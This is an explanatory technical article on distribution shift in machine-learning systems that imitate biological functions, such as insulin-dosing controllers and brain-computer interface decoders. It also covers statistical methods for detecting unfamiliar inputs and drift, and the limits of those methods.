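# Distribution shift in machine-learning systems that imitate biological functions: failures outside the training data, and how they are detected

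## What a learned imitation of a biological function is, and why it can fail outside its training data

Some machine-learning systems imitate a part of the body or do its work. A program that doses insulin does part of the work of a pancreas. A program that turns brain signals into words or cursor movements replaces a pathway that injury or disease has cut. Other programs predict what neurons would do, imitating brain tissue without replacing it. Engineers build these systems from examples, such as recordings from people or animals or runs of a simulator, rather than by writing down the rule that the organ follows, which in most cases nobody fully knows. They adjust the parameters of a general-purpose function, usually a neural network, until its output matches the examples or scores well on them.

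A learned imitation tends to be good where training examples were plentiful. Its quality elsewhere is unknown, and the situations missing from the examples are often rare and dangerous. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and those that don't are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A shift that builds up over time while a system is in use is usually called drift.

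### Three families of system

A healthy pancreas releases insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, in amounts that follow the glucose level from minute to minute. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) worn on the body, estimates glucose every few minutes. The pump gives basal insulin, a steady background supply, and bolus insulin, single doses for meals or high glucose. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm usually forecasts glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead and changes the basal rate or gives a tiny bolus, commonly every five minutes. The system is a closed loop because each dose changes the glucose readings that the algorithm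 receives next.

The standard measure of success is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Glucose above this range is called hyperglycaemia, and glucose below it is called hypoglycaemia, which can lead to seizure, coma or death when severe.

Insulin-dosing systems on sale mostly use engineered rather than learned control. Model predictive control searches for the dose with the best predicted result under an explicit model of the body. Proportional-integral-derivative control reacts to how far glucose is from its target, for how long, and how fast it is moving. Fuzzy logic applies graded if-then rules. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes a learned controller that uses CGM readings, insulin on board (insulin from earlier doses that is still active) and meal history to recommend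 a bolus and a meal. It learns its dosing rule, or policy, through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator. Its score penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* defines an intracortical brain–computer interface as a surgically implanted device that bypasses the damaged pathway from brain to muscle by reading neural signals directly. Its electrodes detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal, and a computer counts them in short time bins to estimate firing rates. The decoder is the model that turns this activity into an intended movement, word or command. To train a cursor decoder in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, the participant watched a cursor travel to a target by itself and imagined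 making the movement. A first decoder was trained on the recorded activity paired with the cursor's velocity. In a second round of calibration, the participant steered the cursor with that decoder while sideways errors were damped. Recalibration means updating a decoder later to fit the current brain signals. Speech decoders need an extra stage. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), the decoder built for a man with paralysis estimates the probability of each phoneme (a unit of speech sound) every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then finds the most likely words.

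An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting neural activity from what an animal or person sees or does. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes one for the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings of neurons in mice watching natural video. The model has a core shared by all the mice, so fitting it to a new mouse takes little data.

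### What can shift

Write x for the input and y for the quantity the system has to get right. For the encoding model, x is the video and y the neurons' responses. For a decoder, x is the firing rates and y the intended movement. For glucose, x is the recent readings, doses and meals, and y the glucose that follows. Training data are a sample from a joint distribution of x and y, and distribution shift means that

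P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y).

If the two distributions are close, the error in use should be close to the error in testing. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states this condition for predicting cancer recurrence at different hospitals.

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), and either factor can change. A change in P(x) alone, called covariate shift, means the system receives different inputs while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, if the same mouse is shown flickering noise instead of natural video, the mouse model receives new images, but the animal's neurons respond to any given image by much the same rule as before.

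A change in P(y|x), or concept shift, means that the same input now has a different correct answer. This happens with recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* lists several causes: the electrode array moves in the tissue, the device degrades, and single neurons change physiologically. Baseline firing rates can change within minutes, and what a neuron responds to often changes over days. A firing pattern that accompanied an intention to move the cursor left on Monday may accompany a different intention by Friday, so a decoder fitted on Monday gets steadily worse.

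Concept shift, a change in P(y|x), is a harder problem than a change in P(x). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that reweighting or aligning the data can often partly correct for a change in P(x), because some part of the process that generated the data has stayed stable, whereas after a change in P(y|x) the learned mapping is wrong. Concept shift can also happen while the inputs look ordinary, in which case it can be detected only from outcomes.

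P(x) and P(y|x) can change at the same time, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out. An apparent change in P(y|x) can come from a changed mechanism, biased selection of cases, or a hidden variable whose distribution has changed. Insulin sensitivity is one such hidden variable. The controller that Kwon and colleagues studied cannot observe it, so two patients with identical readings, doses and meals can have different glucose an hour later, and moving from one patient to the other looks like a change in P(y|x). If x included a measurement of sensitivity, the same difference would be a change in P(x).

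If the training data contain no inputs from some region, P_train(y|x) is undefined there, so the question of whether it has changed has no answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this gap leaves the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined. Medical emergencies often fall into such gaps.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training minimises an average error over n examples,

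(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model and ℓ its error on one example. Inputs outside the data do not appear in the sum. Take a toy forecaster whose only input is current glucose x, and suppose that x never falls below 70 in the training data. Here are two candidates:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + k · max(0, 70 − x)

At 70 and above, the second term is zero, so f and g agree. At x = 50 they differ by 20k, where k can be any number. More data from above 70 cannot determine k.

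Testing a model on held-out examples does not show how it will behave outside its training data if those examples come from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this problem its usual name. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in deployment. These predictors may differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure of underspecification that reflects how many ways there are to fit the data and still produce different out-of-distribution predictions. Choosing among such predictors requires something other than the data. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, ties this to the no-free-lunch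 theorem, on which no algorithm can generalise to every possible environment without assumptions about how the data arise. A model that imitates an organ would need assumptions about physiology.

In living tissue, different underlying mechanisms can also produce the same normal behaviour. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, modelled the pyloric circuit, a small network of neurons that drives a rhythm in the crustacean stomach. Each model has 34 conductances, numbers that set how readily current flows through a cell's membrane and how strongly one cell acts on another. The researchers searched for settings that reproduced the rhythm of real animals and kept 100. These models produced similar rhythms, although their conductances varied many-fold. The researchers then multiplied the conductances by random factors,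 with 1,000 draws for each size of disturbance, and counted how often the normal rhythm survived. The models differed in how much disturbance they could tolerate, even though their original rhythms were similar.

Crabs show the same pattern. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that the expression of ion-channel genes varies two- to six-fold between animals whose rhythms are almost indistinguishable. The circuits fail at different temperatures in different individuals. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* describes rhythms that are very consistent from animal to animal at moderate temperatures but diverge at extreme ones. So a model could match every recording made at moderate temperatures and still mispredict the temperature at which a circuit fails.

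### Shortcuts

Training often produces one of the simpler functions that fit the data, and the simplest may rely on a correlation that holds only in the training data. This is called shortcut learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a case small enough to treat mathematically. The true rule is exclusive-or, meaning that the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. The data also contain a false cue that correlates linearly with the label. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the false cue eventually suppresses the true rule. The paper proves that the cue inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. A model that relies on such a cue can be accurate on average but no better than guessing wherever the correlation is absent or reversed.

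A model trained on brain recordings can learn a shortcut, which is to recognise the person. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined large pretrained models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. One of their datasets, on chronic stress, has 70 recordings from 17 people, 14 of whom have the same label in every recording, so a model that has learned to recognise those 14 can label their recordings correctly. An earlier evaluation, with the same people in both training and test data, had reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. When Lin and colleagues made sure that no person appeared in both, three pretrained models and five classical methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

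That comparison is a little unfair, since 0.90 was the best of four random splits and the worst gave 0.67. Stronger evidence comes from inside the models, where differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times the share of variation expected from random noise in all 12 pairings of model and dataset. Identity information also interfered with decoding. Erasing the directions that encoded it improved decoding by 6 to 12 percentage points on the main datasets in which the same person appears under both labels.

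Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) observe in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that developers usually discover shortcuts in medical image classifiers only after the classifiers start making errors.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a model's error is 1 at 99.9% of moments and 100 at the remaining 0.1%. The mean error is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099.

If a model's error is usually 1 but rises to 100 at 0.1% of moments, its mean error rises only from 1 to 1.099. For a sensor that gives a reading every five minutes, 0.1% of moments is about two readings a week.

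Training a model to reduce its average error can also make its rare failures worse. A second model with an error of 0.9 at ordinary moments and 190 at the rare ones has a mean error of about 1.089. By that measure it is an improvement over the first model, even though its errors at the rare moments are nearly twice as large.

Real emergencies can be rarer than this. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* reports a trial in which participants on closed-loop therapy spent a median of 0.04% of the time with glucose below 54 mg/dL, or about four minutes a week. This is excellent for the patients, but it leaves very little data for training or testing a model on severe lows. Developers can give such moments more weight in the score, but only if the data contain them.

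### Why biology makes the problem harder

Insulin requirements differ between people and change over time within one person. *Islet cells in human type 1 diabetes* cites observations of 114 people in whom the coefficient of variation of daily insulin requirements (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was as high as 46% in children aged one to six, against about 36% in teenagers and young adults. Within one adult or child, requirements vary by about 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours, and *Coming of age* gives an outer range of one-third to three times the planned dose, even without illness. Requirements also change more slowly, over years. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* found that they more than double in children and adolescents in the 48 months after diagnosis. A controller that fitted a ten-year-old well at diagnosis would therefore be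 dosing a patient with very different requirements by age fourteen.

Simulators leave out some of this variation. The UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators have recognised since 2008 for testing insulin algorithms, had no daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity in its 2008 and 2013 versions. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* recounts that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner until a 2017 version added the rhythm. A policy trained in one of the older versions would have encountered a distribution shift on an ordinary morning, because real patients' insulin sensitivity varies with the time of day.

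Developers often cannot solve this problem by collecting data from the missing situations. It would be unethical, for example, to induce severe hypoglycaemia in a patient to see what a controller does. Kwon and colleagues note that retraining a medical controller by trial and error on the patient is unethical for the same reason.

Organs also have reserve mechanisms that start working only under stress, so ordinary recordings never show them. When glucose falls too low, the body can release glucagon, a hormone that raises it again. The 2008 simulator had no such response and underestimated hypoglycaemia. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes the 2013 revision, which added glucagon and changed the action of insulin below a glucose threshold. Like the term max(0, 70 − x) in the toy forecaster, both additions have an effect only below a threshold,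 so data from above it cannot reveal them.

Measures that describe a circuit's normal activity can fail to describe its activity under stress. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, analysed 94,844 twenty-second stretches of pyloric activity from 426 crabs under normal and disturbed conditions. Burst period and phase describe the regular rhythm well, and 57% of the stretches were regular. In many of the others, one neuron had fallen silent or the bursts had lost their order, and those measures no longer described the circuit's activity. A model that outputs only a period and a phase cannot represent such a state, however well it fits the normal one.

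### Shift without failure

A shifted input does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how 14 shifts affected pretrained models for tabular data. They classed seven as benign. Accuracy fell by at most 4.8 percentage points under these shifts and rose under two of them, including by 2.3 points on data about hospital readmission of people with diabetes. Most detectors of unfamiliar data still raised frequent alarms on the benign shifts, and the researchers' own method raised one in at least 92% of its tests on the diabetes data.

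The reason is simple arithmetic. Let M be the set of inputs that a model gets wrong. If each input has one right answer and only P(x) changes, the error rate changes by

P_deploy(M) − P_train(M).

Inputs can shift a long way without landing in M, and a shift can also move them out of M. The harm depends on where the new inputs fall relative to the model's mistakes, and novelty by itself is a poor guide to that. However, the seven benign shifts are benign on average, and average accuracy can improve while accuracy on a rare and dangerous group of cases gets worse.

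Some imitations of biological functions do work on unfamiliar inputs. The mouse-cortex model learned from natural video but also accurately predicted responses to noise patterns and static images. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports accurate predictions for patterns resembling drifting gratings and for moving random dots as well. Trials of automated insulin delivery have under-represented older adults, yet in a crossover trial of 82 people aged 65 to 86, reviewed by Galeano and colleagues, time in the target glucose range rose by 8.9 percentage points and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.57% to 1.58%. The controller in that trial was engineered to correct itself continually from sensor readings, so the result does not transfer directly to a learned policy. Studies of this age group have also often left out frail people and those with several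 illnesses, whose insulin needs are the least predictable.

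## How unfamiliar inputs and slow drift are detected

A monitor is a separate check on a system's inputs, outputs or outcomes that raises an alarm when they look wrong. Some monitors score one input at a time, which suits sudden events such as a sensor fault. Others compare a stretch of recent data with a reference stretch, which suits drift, because a slow change may not make any single reading look odd.

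A single-input monitor computes a score s(x) that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold. Developers seldom have examples of the emergencies they worry about, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data, commonly so that 95% of those inputs pass. This convention comes from research on image classifiers. On a glucose sensor that takes 288 readings a day, it would produce about 14 false alarms daily.

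Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If x is a random familiar input and x′ a random unfamiliar one, then

AUROC = P(s(x′) > s(x)) + ½ P(s(x′) = s(x)).

Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Many papers also report a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

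### Scores for a single input

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit fᵢ(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

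s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x).

Low confidence can help identify inputs unlike a classifier's training data, but classifiers are often confident about such inputs too, because the probabilities have to sum to one over the known classes and the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Subtler shifts were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs.

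Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

where T is a constant, often 1. Large logits give low energy, and training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. With T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x). For familiar inputs the first term tends to be low and the second high, so they partly cancel and information is lost. Liu and colleagues show one familiar and one unfamiliar image with softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six unfamiliar datasets the energy score cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC barely moved, from 0.909 to 0.919, and on two of the six it fell. The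 score still fails when an unfamiliar input happens to produce large logits, which nothing in ordinary training prevents.

Softmax and energy scores both need classes. A glucose forecaster outputs a number, so its monitor has to use something else, such as the network's internal features. These are the activations z(x) in a late layer, just before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix V shared by all classes, then measured the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

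s(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by V⁻¹ measures distance relative to the usual spread of familiar features, so a deviation counts more in directions where those features vary less. A model without classes can use a single mean.

The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on a trained network and rejected it for every class. They proposed the distance to the k-th nearest training example instead:

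s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

with every feature vector first scaled to length one. This assumes nothing about the shape of the data. On a network trained on small photographs the average miss rate was 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis score. The averages hide a lot, though: the Mahalanobis score missed 6% of one collection of scenes and 84% of another. Nearest-neighbour distance has its own weaknesses. It performs poorly without the scaling, it requires storing features for the training set, and it will flag rare but legitimate inputs because they have few neighbours.

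A fifth approach trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend about five networks, each trained on all the data from a different random start. For a numerical forecast, network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². If μ* is the average of the M means, the variance of the combined forecast is

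(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The first term is the noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. The two toy forecasters f and g from the discussion of underspecification agree at or above 70 mg/dL and differ by 20k at 50 mg/dL. If they form an ensemble, the disagreement term is zero at or above 70 mg/dL and 100k² at 50 mg/dL. Underspecification is a problem elsewhere, but here it helps detect unfamiliar inputs. This works only if the networks differ outside the training data. If five networks have all learned the same shortcut, they will make the same errors, and the disagreement term will stay small.

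Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training several networks. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Leaving it on during use and running the same input many times gives a spread of outputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets that spread as approximate Bayesian uncertainty about the model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation for cases where the dropout rate has not been tuned to the data, because uncertainty about a model has to depend on the data. They preferred to regard dropout as an ensemble with shared parameters, and their ensembles of separately trained networks performed as well or better.

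### When a density model rates the wrong data as likely

Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to learn the probability density p(x) of the familiar ones and raise an alarm when it is low. This seems more principled than using the scores above, which are all by-products of a model built for another task, but it can go badly wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers, which averaged 2.39 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), than to held-out images of animals and vehicles, which averaged 3.46. Two other types of density model had the same fault. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

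Part of the explanation is that an input can have high density under a model without being typical. Suppose a monitor models a day of standardised glucose changes as 288 independent Gaussian values with mean zero. The day with the highest density under that model is a perfectly flat line, but no real day looks like that, and it probably means the sensor is stuck. In a simplified class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result largely to the variances of the two datasets.

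Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x|familiar), and density models estimate only the denominator. A more accurate density model can therefore be a worse detector. In their example, familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean wrongly placed far to the left of 0 approaches 0.92, because it gives larger values higher unfamiliarity scores.

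### Comparing recent data with a reference

Drift monitors compare distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of recent data P from reference data Q is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as recent data fall where the reference has little density. If both are Gaussian, with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, then

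KL(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²)/(2σ_Q²) − ½.

If the reference glucose readings have a mean of 150 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 50, a rise in the mean to 175 gives a divergence of 0.125. Doubling the standard deviation gives 0.81, while halving it gives 0.32, so the measure is more sensitive to increases in variability than to decreases. MINDFUL, a drift measure for brain-controlled cursors, uses this divergence. The Gaussian version depends only on means and variances, so a day spent alternating between highs and lows can give a divergence of zero if it has the same mean and variance as a steadier reference day.

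Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the Gaussian assumption. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference data and y and y′ from the recent data. If points resemble others in their own window more than those in the other window, the value is positive. With this kernel it is zero only for identical distributions. The analyst has to choose the width h, and a poor choice can leave the test nearly blind to the change that matters. The usual way to set an alarm level is to shuffle the points between windows many times and see how large the value gets by chance. Shuffling assumes that the points are independent, which glucose readings five minutes apart are not, so the test will raise alarms too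 often unless the analyst shuffles whole blocks of readings.

Control charts come from factory quality control. The basic chart raises an alarm when a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its reference mean. If readings are independent and Gaussian, it raises a false alarm about once every 370 readings, or roughly every 31 hours at 288 readings a day. It is slow to catch small, lasting shifts, and takes about 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

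A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where z_t is the latest deviation in standard deviations and k is an allowance, often 0.5. An alarm follows when S_t exceeds a limit, say 5. In normal operation the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and passes 5 after about ten readings. A second sum with the sign of z_t reversed catches downward shifts.

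Drift tests can be too sensitive to use on a living body. In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 hours of glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes who used a closed-loop insulin pump. The first 100 readings, taken over a little more than eight hours overnight without meals, served as the reference. Four established monitoring methods all raised an alarm before any reading left the range of 4 to 12 mmol/L (72 to 216 mg/dL). The mean had changed, but glucose always changes, and a normal rise after breakfast can look like drift when compared with overnight readings.

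Bastian and colleagues changed the hypothesis so that their test raises an alarm only if the mean moves more than a chosen distance Δ from its reference value. The test locates changes by comparing adjacent blocks of readings, then compares the mean of each new segment with the reference mean. With Δ = 4 mmol/L, it raised no alarm in the whole recording. The recording covers one person and contains no harmful episode, so it shows only that the test raises fewer false alarms. The evidence that it catches real changes comes from simulations. A test of means is also unsuited to detecting a brief, dangerous low.

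### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecast into an interval with a guaranteed probability, at least 1 − α, of containing the true value. The developer keeps n examples out of training, computes the error |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| on each, and sets q to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error. The interval for a new input x is f(x) ± q. With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest error.

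The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is at most q with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the forecaster is poor, though its intervals will then be wide.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, which the coverage guarantee depends on. If errors are Gaussian and an illness doubles their spread, a 95% interval will contain the outcome only 67% of the time, with no change in width to signal the problem. Successive readings from one person are not exchangeable even when the person is well. The guarantee is also an average over all moments, so the 5% of misses it permits could include every severe low.

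Two repairs partly help. If only P(x) has changed, the developer can give more weight to the held-out examples that resemble current inputs, if any exist. Alternatively, the system can widen its intervals after each miss and narrow them after each hit. This restores the long-run hit rate even if P(y|x) changes, but it takes some misses first and works only where the true outcome becomes known.

The same ranking argument can set the threshold for any single-input score. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score ranks in the top 1% of familiar scores, its false-alarm rate will be about 1%, as long as familiar inputs stay exchangeable. This threshold does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs.

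### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose one glucose reading in 10,000 is dangerous. At 288 readings a day that is one every 35 days. A monitor catches 95% of dangerous readings and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Each day there are

288 × 0.0001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.027 true alarms, and

288 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms.

Real alarms make up 0.027/(0.027 + 2.88), or 0.94%, of all alarms. The user gets about three false alarms a day and a real one every five weeks.

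Catching more of the dangerous readings would hardly help, since even perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

A high AUROC can hide this. If familiar and unfamiliar scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of about 0.997. Many papers would count an AUROC of 0.90 as good, but a monitor with that value catches only about 30% of dangerous readings at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. In a test where 4.5% of news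 stories came from unfamiliar subjects, their score had an AUROC of 0.92 and a precision–recall area of 0.56.

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than the hundredfold expected if readings were independent, because whatever disturbs one reading often disturbs the next. It also delays true alarms by five minutes.

### What monitoring the inputs cannot detect

If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, the change can be detected only from outcomes, because any score computed from x alone has the same distribution before and after. A 30-minute glucose forecast can be checked against the actual reading half an hour later, and a cumulative sum of the errors can reveal a lasting bias. Such a change is harder to detect in a brain–computer interface because nobody records what the user intended. In a closed loop, if the body needs more insulin and the controller supplies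 it, glucose may stay steady, and the drift then appears in the doses.

Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless novelty, as they did on Nguyen and colleagues' benign shifts. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers count only new kinds of object as unfamiliar, while others include changes of style or setting. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes, keeping the model accurate is a better goal than detecting the change, but the two goals can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images, a standard way to improve detection, its accuracy on images with ordinary distortions fell by more than 10%.

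Some unfamiliar inputs are also easier to miss for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests of 40 methods on images with added artefacts. Most were worse at detecting artefacts that looked unlike the region the model relies on. For a classifier of red skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones.

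### Whether OOD detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detection score can work everywhere. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. This is impossible when the two distributions may overlap in any way, because an input that both can produce has no correct label, and familiar data carry no information about how often the unfamiliar source produces it.

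Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the set of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the prospects for detection are better under realistic assumptions. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. A finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and the data don't show whether a gap belongs to the familiar region. They then relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution, with no upper limit that holds for all distributions. Detection is learnable in this weaker sense if a minimum distance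 separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if either has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, one amount of data is enough for all the distributions considered.

A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when a digit classifier receives a photograph of a dog, but much less plausible in physiology. Glucose falling to 45 mg/dL passes through 75 and 65, with no gap between an ordinary low and the start of an emergency.

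### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained to tell familiar classes apart is not trained to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. In such a case, the features lack the information needed to separate the new class from the familiar ones, and no formula applied to them can recover it.

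Confidence scores can also mislead because a model may be unsure which class a familiar input belongs to. On ordinary images containing several objects, softmax confidence and related scores separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Disagreement between models is a limited signal because it reflects uncertainty about which model is right, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, more familiar data made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse.

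Li and colleagues measured how much detection error came from the features and how much from the scoring by training a linear classifier on features labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, which a real monitor would not have. Even with the largest network they tested, this ideal detector's error stayed above 5% on a hard dataset, and the best ordinary score had a higher error. Using only the most informative feature directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection of others worse, and they can't be chosen in advance without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

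Several 2026 papers qualify or extend this criticism. Some reported failures come from mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector of unfamiliar documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the data used to define familiar. After memos were removed and the detector was retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. Detectors still fell short across 19 clean settings, where a classifier given labels for the unfamiliar data could find them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In tests on predicting the properties of materials, *MOOD* (2026) found that the features held a weak signal for two of five tasks, which detectors mostly missed, and essentially no signal for the other three.

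*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar data tend to do better but need complete and relevant data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of this advantage remains when the unfamiliar data come from a new source. They fitted a linear detector to the features of image classifiers. In the usual test, on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, its average AUROC was 0.945 on one benchmark. When they held out that whole dataset and fitted the detector on others, the average fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that requires no fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause a similar drop. This suggests that training a medical device's monitor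 on past faults may do little to help it detect a new kind of fault.

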